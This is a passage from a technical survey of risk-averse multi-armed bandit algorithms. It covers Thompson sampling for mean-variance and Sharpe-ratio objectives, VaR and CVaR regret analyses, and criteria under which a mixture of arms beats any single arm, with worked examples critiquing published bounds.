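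Hu and colleagues compared RALCB with MV-LCB on 15 normal arms over 30,000 rounds. When the aim was to minimise variance, RALCB pulled the best arm 27,443 times in a single run and MV-LCB pulled it 4,363 times. Much of this difference comes from tuning. Their MV-LCB has an interval √8 times as wide as the one Sani and colleagues recommend, so it needs about eight times as many pulls to drop an arm. RALCB takes an upper bound θ on tail heaviness, and its guarantee requires θ to be at least the largest standard deviation, here 0.92. With that value the interval would be far too wide to separate any of these arms in 30,000 rounds, but the reported pull counts correspond to a θ of roughly 0.1. The experiment is better evidence that narrow intervals work well in practice than that either rule is better.

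They also tested RALCB on stock prices from 1996 to 2021, choosing one of 30 stocks each week. It ended with slightly more wealth than an equal split across all 30 (7.50 against 7.35 times the starting amount), but its volatility was 0.29 against 0.19. A learner limited to one stock at a time cannot diversify, and in this case that mattered more for risk than the choice of algorithm.

### One rule for both orders

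MV-LCB's regret has the right order for fixed arms but not in the worst case. ExpExp with T^(2/3) exploratory pulls has the right order in the worst case but explores more than it needs to on easy problems. Shortening ExpExp's exploration to f(T)·log T pulls does not help, because a gap of about 1/√(f(T)·log T) then leads to a loss of almost order T. Sani and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could do well on both kinds of problem, and Vakili and Zhao left open whether a single policy can reach both orders without changing its parameters.

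If the learner knows T and the best arm is unique, the exact formula suggests that combining the two rules is enough. The learner pulls the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely above another's. After at most about T^(2/3) pulls, it stops exploring and commits to the arm with the best estimate. For fixed arms, the intervals separate after about log T/Δ² pulls, far fewer than T^(2/3) when T is large, so the regret is of order log T. When the gaps are too small for the intervals to separate in time, exploration adds regret of at most order T^(2/3). The final choice also adds at most this order, because after T^(2/3) pulls the learner is unlikely to pick an arm whose gap is much larger than T^(−1/3).

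This rule would still incur T^(2/3) regret when arms are tied. The learner needs that many pulls to rule out a gap of T^(−1/3), and ignoring a gap of that size makes the worst-case regret large.

The problem is also harder when the learner does not know T. Suppose it has settled on the slightly worse of two nearly tied arms. If it never switches, it loses Δ in every later round. If it switches, it will at some point have pulled the two arms equally often, and if the run ends then, the path regret is about TΓ²/4. In the ordinary problem, correcting an early mistake adds no further regret, but under path regret the correction itself adds variance, and the amount depends on when the run ends.

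## Thompson sampling for mean-variance and the Sharpe ratio

The confidence-bound rules for mean-variance depend on an interval width, and a width that is safe on every problem often makes the learner explore for a very long time. Thompson sampling, which Thompson introduced in 1933, avoids the interval. For each arm, the learner keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the arm's unknown parameters that combines a starting guess (the prior) with the rewards so far. In each round it draws one set of parameters from each posterior, computes each arm's score under those parameters, and pulls the arm with the best score. It therefore pulls each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is the best one, as *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes.

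Thompson sampling explores because its draws are random. Suppose the arms are normal with variance 1 and the learner wants the arm with the highest mean, μ₁. After s pulls of an arm with average reward μ̂, it draws a mean for that arm from a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and variance 1/s. The draws for a rarely pulled arm vary widely, so that arm sometimes has the highest draw and gets pulled. The chance that an arm with gap Δ draws a value above μ₁ is about exp(−sΔ²/2), which falls to 1/T after 2·log T/Δ² pulls, the Lai–Robbins number. *Thompson sampling* (2026) shows that the pull count is close to this number in a typical run as well as on average.

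### Drawing a mean and a variance

Zhu and Tan (2020), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits*, brought the method to risk-aware bandits. They assume normal rewards with variance at most 1 and work with the precision τ = 1/σ². Their prior is the Normal-Gamma distribution, which keeps its form after every update. After s pulls of an arm with average μ̂ and sample variance σ̂², the learner draws

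τ from a Gamma distribution with shape (s + 1)/2 and rate (1 + s·σ̂²)/2,

θ from a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and variance 1/s.

The sampled variance is 1/τ and the sampled mean is θ. When a new reward X arrives, the average becomes (s·μ̂ + X)/(s + 1), the shape grows by 1/2, and the rate grows by (s/(s + 1))·(X − μ̂)²/2. A reward far from the average raises the rate more, which makes high variances more plausible.

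In an exact Normal-Gamma posterior, θ has variance 1/(τs). Zhu and Tan replace this with 1/s, the value for the noisiest arm they allow. This makes the draws of θ and τ independent, which the proof requires, but the learner then explores low-variance arms more than the data justify.

They build three algorithms from these draws. In each, the learner pulls the arm with the smallest score:

- MTS (mean Thompson sampling) uses σ̂² − ρθ.
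- VTS (variance Thompson sampling) uses 1/τ − ρμ̂.
- MVTS (mean-variance Thompson sampling) uses 1/τ − ρθ.

MTS suits large ρ, where the mean decides the ranking, and VTS suits small ρ. MVTS spares the learner from having to decide which case applies. (The pseudocode for MTS has s·σ̂² + 1 in place of σ̂², which would penalise an arm for being pulled often, but the proof uses σ̂².)

### Two ways to mistake a bad arm for a good one

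Zhu and Tan measure path regret, and charge each pull of a wrong arm Δᵢ + 2Mᵢ², where Mᵢ is the largest difference between the mean of arm i and that of any other arm. This counts the exploration variance at least twice. Their Theorem 3 bounds the regret of MVTS, for large T, by

Σᵢ max{ 2/Γᵢ², 1/h(σᵢ²/σ₁²) } · (Δᵢ + 2Mᵢ²) · log T, with h(x) = (x − 1 − log x)/2,

where arm 1 is the best arm and the sum covers the others.

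A wrong arm's sampled score can beat the best arm's true score only if its sampled mean is above μ₁ or its sampled variance is below σ₁². After s pulls, the first has probability of about exp(−s·Γᵢ²/2) and the second about exp(−s·h(σᵢ²/σ₁²)). The maximum appears because the learner has to make both rare, so the number of pulls depends on whichever probability falls more slowly.

This argument overestimates the number of pulls, because one misleading draw is often not enough to get an arm pulled. Suppose the arms at ρ = 1 are arm B of the earlier example (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4) and a second arm with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. Telling the variances apart takes only about 1.2·log T pulls, but the means differ by only 0.2, so the theorem allows 50·log T pulls. The Lai–Robbins argument requires only about 3.3·log T, because slightly overestimating the second arm's mean would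 not make up for its much larger variance. If the two means were equal, the theorem's bound would be infinite.

More seriously, the proof assumes that the worse arm has both the lower mean and the higher variance, a condition missing from the theorem. Arms A and B violate it, since A has the higher mean and B the lower variance. At ρ = 4, B is better by 0.04 and the formula gives 50·log T pulls of A. But a normal arm with a mean about 0.009 higher than A's and a variance about 0.004 lower would match B, and no learner can rule out that A is such an arm with fewer than about 22,500·log T pulls. As ρ approaches 4.2, where A and B tie, the required multiple of log T grows without limit while the formula's stays at 50. The theorem is therefore false for such pairs, where risk and return conflict. The algorithm is probably sound, because a rough calculation of how often its draws from A beat B's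 score also gives about 22,500·log T pulls.

### Where the bound matches the lower bound

The bound is accurate at the two extremes of ρ, where only one kind of mistake matters. As ρ tends to 0, only the variance counts, and the learner needs log T/h(σᵢ²/σ₁²) pulls of arm i. Here h is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same mean and these variances, so the number of pulls matches the lower bound, including the constant. For variances of 0.1 and 0.2, this is about 6.5·log T pulls. The MV-LCB guarantee for the same gap is 10,000·log T, but it holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, whereas MVTS relies on normal rewards. For arms with nearly equal variances, Zhu and Tan claim only that the bound has the right order.

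As ρ tends to infinity, the number of pulls of a wrong arm i becomes 2·log T/Γᵢ², as in the ordinary problem. This equals the lower bound if the arm has variance 1. If the arm has variance 0.25 and Γᵢ is small, it is about four times the lower bound, because the learner draws θ with variance 1/s whatever the arm's real variance is.

MTS and VTS have separate guarantees for ranges of ρ near these extremes. The MTS proof treats the wrong arm's variance as zero. A wrong arm can then be chosen once its sampled mean comes within σ₁²/ρ of μ₁, which reduces the effective difference between the means from Γᵢ to Γᵢ − σ₁²/ρ. The guarantee therefore requires ρ to be above σ₁²/Γᵢ for every wrong arm.

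The theorem has no matching lower bound between the extremes. Thompson sampling also does not remove the difficulty with ties, because a learner that draws from two nearly identical posteriors keeps pulling both arms.

### Why a sampled variance is harder to handle

The proof has to show that a wrong arm does not keep producing attractive draws, and that the learner does not neglect the best arm after unlucky early rewards. If the best arm's draw reaches its true score with probability G in each round, the learner waits about 1/G rounds before returning to it. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on G that holds even when the early rewards are misleading.

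The sampled mean follows a normal distribution, whose tails are well understood. The sampled precision follows a Gamma distribution, whose upper tail shrinks only like exp(−βx), where β is the rate, compared with exp(−x²/2) for a standard normal variable. The sampled variance is the reciprocal of the precision and has an even heavier upper tail. After ten pulls with a sample variance of 1, the sampled variance exceeds 3 in about 2.1% of draws, compared with 0.3% for a normal variable with the same mean and standard deviation.

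Vakili and Zhao's tail condition avoids the problem by excluding normal rewards. Zhu and Tan instead prove a lower bound on the Gamma tail: for shape a of at least 2,

P(τ ≥ x) ≥ exp(−βx)·(1 + βx)^(a−1)/Γ(a),

where Γ(a) is here the gamma function. With this bound, the expected waiting time for the best arm adds up to less than order log T over the whole run.

### A Bernoulli arm and its twin

Zhu and Tan's fourth algorithm, BMVTS, handles arms whose reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The learner keeps a Beta posterior for each arm's p, starting from the uniform distribution, and adds 1 to the first parameter after each success and to the second after each failure. In each round, it draws θ from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the smallest θ(1 − θ) − ρθ.

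A single parameter now determines both the mean and the variance, and the mean-variance is

p(1 − p) − ρp = (1 − ρ)·p − p².

This is a parabola with its peak at p = (1 − ρ)/2, so p and 1 − ρ − p have the same score. At ρ = 0.2, arms with p = 0.05 and p = 0.75 both score 0.0375, because the second arm's higher mean exactly offsets its higher variance (0.1875 against 0.0475). If the best arm has p = 0.05 and a suboptimal arm has p = 0.6, the suboptimal arm can look good if its p appears to be below 0.05 or above 0.75. The second mistake is far more likely, and the learner needs about 22·log T pulls to rule it out, against 1.7·log T for the first.

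The regret bound for BMVTS accordingly contains the maximum of 1/(2Γᵢ²) and 1/(2(1 − ρ − p₁ − pᵢ)²). The second term is included even when the best arm's twin would not have a valid probability. With ρ = 0.2, a best arm at 0.9 and a wrong arm at 0.1, the twin would have probability −0.1, yet the formula still gives 12.5·log T pulls, while the lower bound is about 0.6·log T. For ρ ≥ 1, the score always improves as p increases, so the problem becomes the ordinary bandit problem.

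### The experiments

Zhu and Tan tested the Gaussian algorithms on the 15 normal arms that Sani and colleagues had used, with means from 0.1 to 0.79 and variances from 0.05 to 0.85. They averaged results over 500 runs of 30,000 rounds and varied ρ from 0.001 to 1000. VTS had the lowest regret at ρ = 0.001 and MTS at ρ = 1000, while VTS, MTS and MVTS performed about equally well at ρ = 1. MVTS matched VTS for small ρ and MTS for large ρ, and it beat MV-LCB at every value. BMVTS also beat a confidence-bound rule on 15 Bernoulli arms for all ρ between 0 and 1.

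Much of the Thompson algorithms' advantage over MV-LCB comes from constants. At ρ = 1, with the width that Sani and colleagues recommend, MV-LCB's guarantee allows about 2,900 pulls of even the worst arm, more than the 2,000 each arm would get from an equal split of the 30,000 rounds. The Thompson algorithms also exploit the fact that rewards are normally distributed.

The experiments are still the best evidence for MVTS on problems where a higher mean can come with a higher variance. At ρ = 1 the best arm has mean 0.55 and variance 0.24. Only five of the 14 other arms have both a lower mean and a higher variance, and the proof does not cover the remaining nine.

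### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio, a common yardstick for investments, divides the average return by its standard deviation. Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak (2025), in *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling*, use a variant with the variance below the line:

SRᵢ = μᵢ/(L₀ + λσᵢ²), higher is better.

L₀ is a small positive constant that keeps the ratio finite, and λ weights risk, so a larger λ means more caution. (The paper writes ρ for λ, but here ρ is risk tolerance, which works in the opposite direction.) The paper favours a ratio because mean-variance ignores the mean when ρ is near 0, whereas the ratio depends on the mean however large λ becomes.

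Dividing the mean by the variance instead of the standard deviation can change the ranking of the arms. An arm with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a higher Sharpe ratio than an arm with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.4 (1 versus 0.75). With the variance in the denominator, λ = 1 and a negligible L₀, the second arm ranks higher (1.875 versus 1).

Regret is again path regret, which is T times the difference between the best arm's ratio and the expected ratio of the whole reward sequence. Because the sequence's variance is in the denominator, this regret isn't a sum of fixed amounts per pull. Shah and colleagues separate the numerator from the denominator and show that the correlation between them adds only a constant. They then replace the sequence's variance with an upper bound that includes the variances of all the arms. This bound is too high even for a learner who pulls only the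 best arm, so their printed formula adds regret for every pull of that arm and grows like T, not log T.

Keeping the actual variance of the sequence repairs this step. When wrong pulls are rare, each one costs about

[Δᵢ·(L₀ + λσᵢ²) + λ·SR₁·Γᵢ²]/(L₀ + λσ₁²),

where Δᵢ is the gap in the ratio. The second term is the exploration variance. For arms A and B with λ = 1 and a negligible L₀, the ratios are 1 and 5, yet each pull of A costs about 26. A noisy reward in an otherwise steady sequence raises the denominator sharply, and exploration variance accounts for only about 1.25 of the cost.

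The algorithm, SRTS, uses the posteriors of MVTS and pulls the arm with the largest θ/(L₀ + λ/τ). Its bound on the number of wrong pulls has the same leading term as that of MVTS, max{2/Γᵢ², 1/h(σᵢ²/σ₁²)} log T. It also has the same weakness, that it does not grow as the ratios of two arms approach each other, although arms with different means and variances can have nearly equal ratios.

The lower bound is firmer. By the Lai–Robbins argument, for arms from a single-parameter family, Shah and colleagues show that regret is at least a constant times

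Σᵢ (Δᵢ/KLᵢ)·(L₀ + λσᵢ²)/(L₀ + λσ²max)·log T,

where KLᵢ is the divergence between arm i and the best arm and σ²max is the largest variance. They explain the difference in constants by the way their upper bound treats mistakes about the mean and about the variance separately. For two similar normal arms, KLᵢ is approximately the sum of a mean term, Γᵢ²/(2σ₁²), and a variance term, (σᵢ² − σ₁²)²/(4σ₁⁴). A learner can use both differences at once, but the upper bound relies on the smaller one alone.

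Shah and colleagues compared SRTS with two confidence-bound methods on ten normal arms over 20,000 rounds, averaged over 500 runs. U-UCB is a general method for risk measures, and UCB-RSSR targets the square of a regularised Sharpe ratio, which is a slightly different goal. SRTS had the lowest regret for every λ from 0.001 to 1000. The regret of all three methods fell as λ grew, which they attribute to wider gaps between the arms. But for large λ the ratio shrinks like 1/λ, so the gaps and the regret shrink too.

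The best arm in this test also depends on L₀. At λ = 1, it has mean 0.27 and variance 0.09 if L₀ is below about 0.0064, and mean 0.41 and variance 0.14 if L₀ is above that.

### One method for many risk measures

Chang and Tan (2021), in *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits*, ask which risk measures allow Thompson sampling to be optimal. They work with arm regret, so exploration variance plays no part. For any class of reward distributions, they generalise the Lai–Robbins bound to

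Σᵢ (Δᵢ/Kᵢ)·log T,

where Kᵢ is the smallest KL divergence between arm i and a distribution in the class that scores at least as well as the best arm.

Their main algorithm, ρ-MTS (ρ stands for the risk measure, and the algorithm is unrelated to MTS), requires a known finite list of possible rewards. The learner keeps a Dirichlet posterior, the many-outcome version of the Beta, over the probabilities of those rewards. It draws a set of probabilities for each arm, computes the risk measure of each drawn distribution and pulls the arm with the best value. The regret matches the lower bound, including the constant, if the risk measure is continuous and "dominant". Continuity means a small change in the distribution function changes the measure's value only slightly. Dominance is a geometric condition which ensures an underrated arm still produces good draws often enough.

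The mean, CVaR and two measures that reweight outcome probabilities, proportional hazard and lookback, satisfy both conditions for any finite list of rewards. For mean-variance, variance and entropic risk, the optimality result covers only lists of two rewards (Bernoulli arms), where it replaces the loose constant of BMVTS with the exact one. The theory excludes VaR because VaR is not continuous and, for an arm like C, can jump after a tiny change in a probability. It also excludes the Sharpe ratio, which does not meet the convexity condition that Chang and Tan use to establish dominance.

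For normal arms, *Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Entropic Risk Bandits* (2021) gives an upper bound that matches the lower bound under entropic risk, defined as (1/γ)·log E[exp(−γX)], where γ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The entropic risk of a normal arm is γ/2 times its mean-variance with ρ = 2/γ, so the two measures rank normal arms identically.

Chang and Tan propose a second algorithm, ρ-NPTS, for rewards between 0 and 1 that aren't limited to a fixed list of values. The learner puts random weights on the rewards already received from an arm, plus one imaginary reward of 1, and scores the weighted sample. In simulations with three arms, 5,000 rounds and 50 runs, its regret stayed close to the lower bound for two combined risk measures, one of them mean-variance plus CVaR. They could not prove that the algorithm is optimal, because their error terms grow with the number of weights,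 which increases with every pull.

Chang (2026) gives a proof in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*. The proof sorts the rewards into a fixed number of bins. The total weights of the bins also follow a Dirichlet distribution, so the error terms stop growing. The result covers every continuous risk measure, including mean-variance and the Sharpe ratio, for rewards between 0 and 1 with a bounded density. Bernoulli arms have no density, so ρ-MTS still covers them but ρ-NPTS does not.

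Chang also extends the theorem to normal arms, with a version that omits the imaginary reward. In a simulation with two normal arms under the Sharpe ratio, its regret followed the lower bound. The extension fails for mean-variance, because without the imaginary reward the learner can only reweight rewards it has already seen. With arms A and B at ρ = 1, B is best, but about one run in 44 begins with a negative reward from B. A single reward has no variance, so B's score is minus that reward, which is positive, and it doesn't change until the learner pulls B again. A's score settles near 0, which is better. With positive probability, the learner never returns to B and loses 0.64 in every round, so the expected regret grows in proportion to T.

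## Risk criteria in general, value-at-risk included, and when a mixture of arms is best

Arm regret scores each arm separately and compares the learner with the arm that has the best score. The benchmark is less obvious when the score applies to the whole reward sequence, because an oracle that knows every distribution may still gain by switching arms along the way. The general theory of risk criteria therefore begins with the oracle's best policy. Under the usual risk measures, the oracle does no better in the long run than one well-chosen arm, but under criteria that favour variability it may have to mix arms forever.

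### An oracle that reacts to its rewards

Vakili and Zhao use two rounds and two normal arms to show that the oracle need not stay with one arm. Arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, arm 2 has mean 1 and variance 2.1, and ρ = 1, so arm 1 has a mean-variance of 1 and arm 2 of 1.1. The squared deviations of two rewards from their average add up to (X₁ − X₂)²/2, so the cumulative mean-variance of a run is

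E[(X₁ − X₂)²/2 − X₁ − X₂], lower is better.

If the learner pulls arm 1 twice, X₁ − X₂ has variance 2 and the run scores 2/2 − 0 = 1.

Suppose instead that the learner pulls arm 1 first and switches to arm 2 if the reward is at least 0.5. After a first reward of x, another pull of arm 1 gives an expected score of (x² + 1)/2 − x, and a pull of arm 2 gives ((x − 1)² + 2.1)/2 − x − 1, which is lower by x − 0.05. Averaged over all first rewards, switching lowers the expected score by 0.352 − 0.05 × 0.309 = 0.337, so the policy scores about 0.66. Switching helps because a high first reward is close to the mean of arm 2, so a pull of arm 2 adds less variance than it would after a typical first reward.

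The example has a flaw, because pulling arm 2 twice scores 4.2/2 − 2 = 0.1, which is better still. A run of T pulls of one arm scores (T − 1)σ² − ρTμ. The factor T − 1, rather than T, favours the noisier arm in short runs, so arm 1 is the better single arm only beyond 11 rounds. The conclusion still holds, because the best policy pulls arm 2 first, switches to arm 1 if the reward is below 0.05, and scores about −0.12.

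Cassel and colleagues describe the same effect for CVaR. With two rewards and α = 5%, the sample CVaR is the lower reward. With arms A and B from the earlier example, the oracle's second pull is A if the first reward was above about 1.47, and B otherwise. If the first reward was high, the second will probably be lower, so its average matters most. If the first reward was modest, the second can only lower the minimum, and the steadier arm B lowers it less.

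### What the oracle does in the long run

Cassel's framework covers all such cases with a function U that gives each distribution a score, where higher is better. The learner's score is U applied to the empirical distribution of its T rewards. Every criterion that is unaffected by the order of the rewards or the length of the run has this form, including mean-variance with its sign reversed, VaR, CVaR and the Sharpe ratio. The largest fall in an investor's wealth from a previous peak does not, because it depends on the order of the rewards.

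The exact oracle is usually intractable, so Cassel and colleagues study its behaviour as T grows. Let pᵢ be the fraction of pulls that go to arm i, and let Fᵢ be that arm's distribution. After many rounds, the empirical distribution is close to the mixture F_p = Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ, however the pulls were chosen or ordered. The framework requires stability, meaning that each arm's empirical distribution converges to the true one and that U changes continuously with the mixture. The long-run score is then U(F_p), so the oracle only has to find the best fractions p and can draw an arm at random with those probabilities in every round, without looking at the rewards.

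A second condition reduces the fractions to a single arm. U is quasiconvex if

U(λF + (1 − λ)G) ≤ max{U(F), U(G)}

for any two distributions F and G and any λ between 0 and 1. A mixture then never scores above the best of its arms, so always pulling that arm is optimal in the long run.

All three main risk measures satisfy this. Mixing adds exploration variance, so it cannot reduce mean-variance below that of the best arm. For CVaR, the proof uses the formula

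CVaR = max over z of [ z − (1/α)·∫₋∞ᶻ F(y) dy ].

The bracket is linear in F, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, which is stronger than quasiconvex. For VaR, both arms' distribution functions are at least α at the larger of their two quantiles, so the mixture's is too, and the mixture's quantile cannot be higher. The same reasoning shows that it cannot be below the smaller quantile. An even mixture of A and B has a 5% quantile of about −0.30, which lies between the arms' own quantiles of −0.645 and 0.142.

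The sum of the 10% and 90% quantiles shows why the continuity requirement also matters. Arm 1 gives a reward between 0 and 1 with probability 10% and between 5 and 50 otherwise, uniformly within each range, and arm 2 always gives 5. Arm 1 scores 1 + 45 = 46 and arm 2 scores 10. Giving arm 2 a tiny share of the pulls raises the 10% quantile from 1 to 5 and barely changes the 90% quantile, so the score comes close to 50. A smaller positive share is always better, but the score drops back to 46 when the share is zero, so no fixed set of fractions is best. The oracle reaches 50 by pulling arm 2 just often enough that fewer than a tenth of the rewards are below 1.

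VaR alone can also jump, as it does for arm C at α = 4%, but Cassel and colleagues prove that a single arm is always optimal for VaR in the long run. They judge a policy by the lowest value to which its score keeps returning, which is −5 for arm C at this level.

### U-UCB and its regret

U-UCB, the confidence-bound method that trailed Thompson sampling in the Sharpe-ratio experiments, comes from this framework. It needs a stronger form of stability with three constants. After n pulls, the empirical distribution of an arm differs from the true one by more than x with probability at most 2·exp(−anx²). A difference of x between two distributions changes U by at most b(x + x^q). In each round the learner pulls the arm with the highest value of

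U(rewards of arm i so far) + 2b·max{s, s^q}, where s = √(c·log t/(a·Nᵢ)) and c > 2.

For mean-variance and CVaR, q = 2, so the margin is extra wide while an arm has few pulls and s is above 1. For VaR, q = 1.

The first of the analysis's two steps bounds the proxy regret, which applies U to the mixture of arms, weighted by how often each was pulled. Proxy regret includes exploration variance, which the sum of the gaps omits, so the alternating algorithm from the example with constant payments has a proxy regret of T/4. U-UCB pulls a wrong arm about 16b²c·log T/(aΔ²) times when its gap Δ is small, and the algorithm's proxy regret is of order K·log T.

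The second step passes from the mixture to the actual rewards, which differ from it by sampling noise of order 1/√T. In general, this noise changes U by a similar amount, which adds up to a loss of order √T over T rounds. The loss is much smaller if U is smooth, meaning that a linear function approximates it with an error proportional to the squared difference between distributions. The noise averages out of the linear part, leaving only the squared error. The cumulative path regret of U-UCB is at most of order K·√(T·log(KT)) in general and K²·log(KT) if U is smooth. Both bounds hold for a fixed set of arms with a unique best one, so they do not conflict with the worst-case T^(2/3) regret for mean-variance. Cassel and colleagues conjecture that the true dependence on the number of arms is milder, but prove no lower bounds.

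| Criterion | Shape | Conditions for √T (up to logarithms) | Further conditions for log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, sign reversed | convex | sub-Gaussian squared rewards | none |
| CVaR | convex | sub-Gaussian rewards | distribution functions that rise steadily through the α-quantile |
| VaR | quasiconvex | sub-Gaussian rewards and the same steady rise | conjecture: distribution functions twice differentiable at the quantile |

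The linear approximation also gives the regret added by a single wrong pull when wrong pulls are rare. For mean-variance it is Δ + Γ², which matches the exact formula. Under a convex criterion this regret is at least the gap, but under VaR it can be smaller. If v is the best arm's VaR and f is its density there, a pull of arm i adds (Fᵢ(v) − α)/f. With B as the best arm, a pull of A adds (0.196 − 0.05)/0.258 = 0.56, although the gap is 0.79. If the two arms had the same VaR, switching between them would add no regret.

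### How firm the value-at-risk bounds are

The steady-rise condition excludes arms whose distribution function is nearly flat at the quantile, where VaR is hard to estimate. As Cassel and colleagues state it, the condition also requires the distribution functions of any two arms to lie within α of each other. That would exclude A and B at α = 5%, since their distribution functions differ by 0.136 at a reward of 0. The proof still works if the steady rise holds only near the quantile, but with larger constants.

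For A and B at α = 5%, the formula for b gives nearly 900 at best, so the guarantee for U-UCB allows more than 20 million·log T pulls of A. A rule built directly on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality needs far fewer. It ranks each arm by its sample quantile at level α + √(log t/Nᵢ) instead of α. This is an upper confidence bound on the VaR, and it needs no assumption about density or tails. The learner stops pulling A once α + 2√(log T/N) falls below 0.196, the probability that A's reward is below B's VaR. This takes about 190·log T pulls.

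It is less clear whether path regret under VaR can always be kept to log T. VaR appears never to be smooth in the required sense, though Cassel and colleagues expect a similar result when the distribution functions are twice differentiable at the quantile. They simulated VaR and CVaR with one arm and three distributions, each violating a different set of conditions. The expected score of the run approached its long-run value more slowly than log T/T, the rate the proof needs, so the step from the mixture to the actual rewards fails for such distributions. But with one arm, the learner and the oracle do the same thing and there is no regret, so the simulation leaves open whether a learner must lose more than log T on these distributions.

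### Regret that does not charge for switching

Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, also allow general criteria but avoid the oracle question by using arm regret. They argue against comparing empirical distributions, as path regret does, because the learner would then incur regret for switching between two equally good arms.

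The criterion is f(μ, σ²), any function of an arm's mean and variance, with low values good and rewards between 0 and 1. If f is continuous, there is an increasing function φ with φ(0) = 0 such that a total error of z in the mean and variance changes f by at most φ(z). The algorithm, φ-LCB, pulls the arm with the smallest value of

f(sample mean, sample variance) − φ(6·√(log T/Nᵢ)).

The 6 adds 1 for the mean to the 5 that MV-LCB uses for the variance. With probability at least 1 − 4K/T, the regret is at most

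Σᵢ 36·Δᵢ·log T/(φ⁻¹(Δᵢ/2))² + Σᵢ Δᵢ.

Every continuous criterion therefore has regret of order log T, but the constant can be very large. For mean-variance, φ(z) = Lz, where L is the larger of 1 and ρ, and the bound is 144L²·log T/Δ per wrong arm. At L = 1 and a gap of 0.1, that is 1,440·log T. If the standard deviation replaces the variance, φ(z) = L√z and the constant is 576,000, because a small error in a variance near zero causes a much larger error in its square root. Zimin and colleagues also give a continuous function whose constant grows like e^(4/Δ). At a gap of 0.1 it is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the logarithmic rate has no practical meaning there.

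The threshold argument that gives √(KT·log T) regret for the ordinary mean also works for mean-variance, because each wrong pull adds only its gap to the regret. The worst-case rate of T^(2/3) therefore does not arise.

Discontinuous criteria are harder. Suppose an arm's score f, where lower is better, is 1 when the mean is exactly 0.5 and the variance exactly 0.1, 1/2 when the variance is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An arm with mean 0.5 and variance 0.1 has the worst score, but its estimates almost never equal those values, so it looks like the best arm and an optimistic learner keeps pulling it. The competing arm in the published example has variance 0.75, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1, but the argument still works if the variance threshold is lowered to 0.2 and the competing arm is a fair coin that pays 0 or 1.

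A more natural jump occurs when the learner wants the best mean among arms whose variance is below a limit. Zimin and colleagues handle this case by adding a first phase to the algorithm. The learner pulls each arm until its confidence interval is less than half as wide as the distance from its estimates to the nearest jump, and then proceeds as before. The regret is again of order log T, provided no arm lies exactly on the limit. The first phase can take up to 324·log T/e² pulls of an arm at distance e from the limit, which is 3.24 million·log T pulls if the arm's variance differs from the limit by 0.01.

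### When a mixture beats every arm

Cassel's result leaves open the case of criteria that are stable but not quasiconvex, where the best fractions may involve several arms. Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-centric Bandits*, study such criteria. For rewards that are never negative, the score is

U_h = ∫₀^∞ h(P(X > x)) dx,

where the distortion h is a function on [0, 1] with h(0) = 0. With h(u) = u this is the mean.

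The main example is the Gini deviation, h(u) = u(1 − u), which the learner tries to maximise. It equals half the expected absolute difference between two independent rewards from the same distribution. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, and both pay 0 otherwise. Each arm scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the learner divides its pulls evenly, the mixture pays 1 half the time and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A learner that settles on either arm falls short of the even mixture by 0.16 in every round, so an algorithm designed to find the single best arm has regret proportional to T. Only the fraction of pulls given to each arm matters, so strict alternation does as well as random choice.

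The reason is the curvature of h. At every level x, the probability that a mixture's reward exceeds x is the weighted average of the arms' probabilities. If h is strictly concave, its value at an average of different numbers is higher than the average of its values at those numbers, so a mixture of different arms scores higher than the weighted average of their scores. Any mixture of two different arms with equal scores therefore beats both. Tatlı and colleagues prove that such a problem exists for every strictly concave h. If h is convex, the inequality reverses, and no mixture can beat the best arm.

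A mixture of arms can score higher than any single arm even when higher rewards always raise the score. Take h(u) = √u, one arm that always gives a reward of 0.5, and another that gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Both score 0.5. An even mixture gives a positive reward with probability 0.625 and a reward of 1 with probability 0.125, so it scores (√0.625 + √0.125)/2 ≈ 0.57.

For increasing distortions with h(1) = 1, the curvature also determines whether the criterion is risk-averse or risk-seeking. A convex h makes the score at most the mean, because it gives less weight to the chance of high rewards, and a concave h makes it at least the mean. CVaR at 5% corresponds to h(u) = max(0, (u − 0.95)/0.05), which is convex. VaR corresponds to a jump from 0 to 1 at u = 0.95, which is neither convex nor concave, so the theorem on convex distortions does not cover it, but Cassel's does.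 Maximising the Gini deviation favours spread. Minimising it is the same as maximising its negative, whose distortion is convex, so a single arm is then best.

Mixtures thus arise mainly when the decision-maker prefers variability. Tatlı and colleagues mention traders who profit from large price movements in either direction, and security patrols that want to be unpredictable. Their version of CVaR also favours variability, since it averages the best outcomes. They describe the CVaR of Cassel and colleagues as risk-seeking too, but it averages the worst rewards, so regret bounds for the two measures concern different goals.

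Some distortions combine both attitudes. For example, the inverted-S curve h(u) = exp(−(−ln u)^β), with β below 1, gives extra weight to extreme outcomes at both ends. The curve is concave for u below 1/e and convex above, so the best choice can be a single arm for some sets of arms and a mixture for others.

### Learning the fractions

The learner must now estimate a set of fractions and make its pulls match them. Tatlı and colleagues restrict the fractions to a grid with spacing ε and measure regret on the mixture of arm distributions, as in proxy regret. Their simplest algorithm, PM-ETC-M, first pulls all arms equally often, computes the score of every mixture on the grid from the empirical distributions, and commits to the best one. It then pulls only the arms that are still short of their share, to make up the difference. The learner must know the gap between the best and second-best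 mixtures on the grid in advance, because the length of the first phase depends on it.

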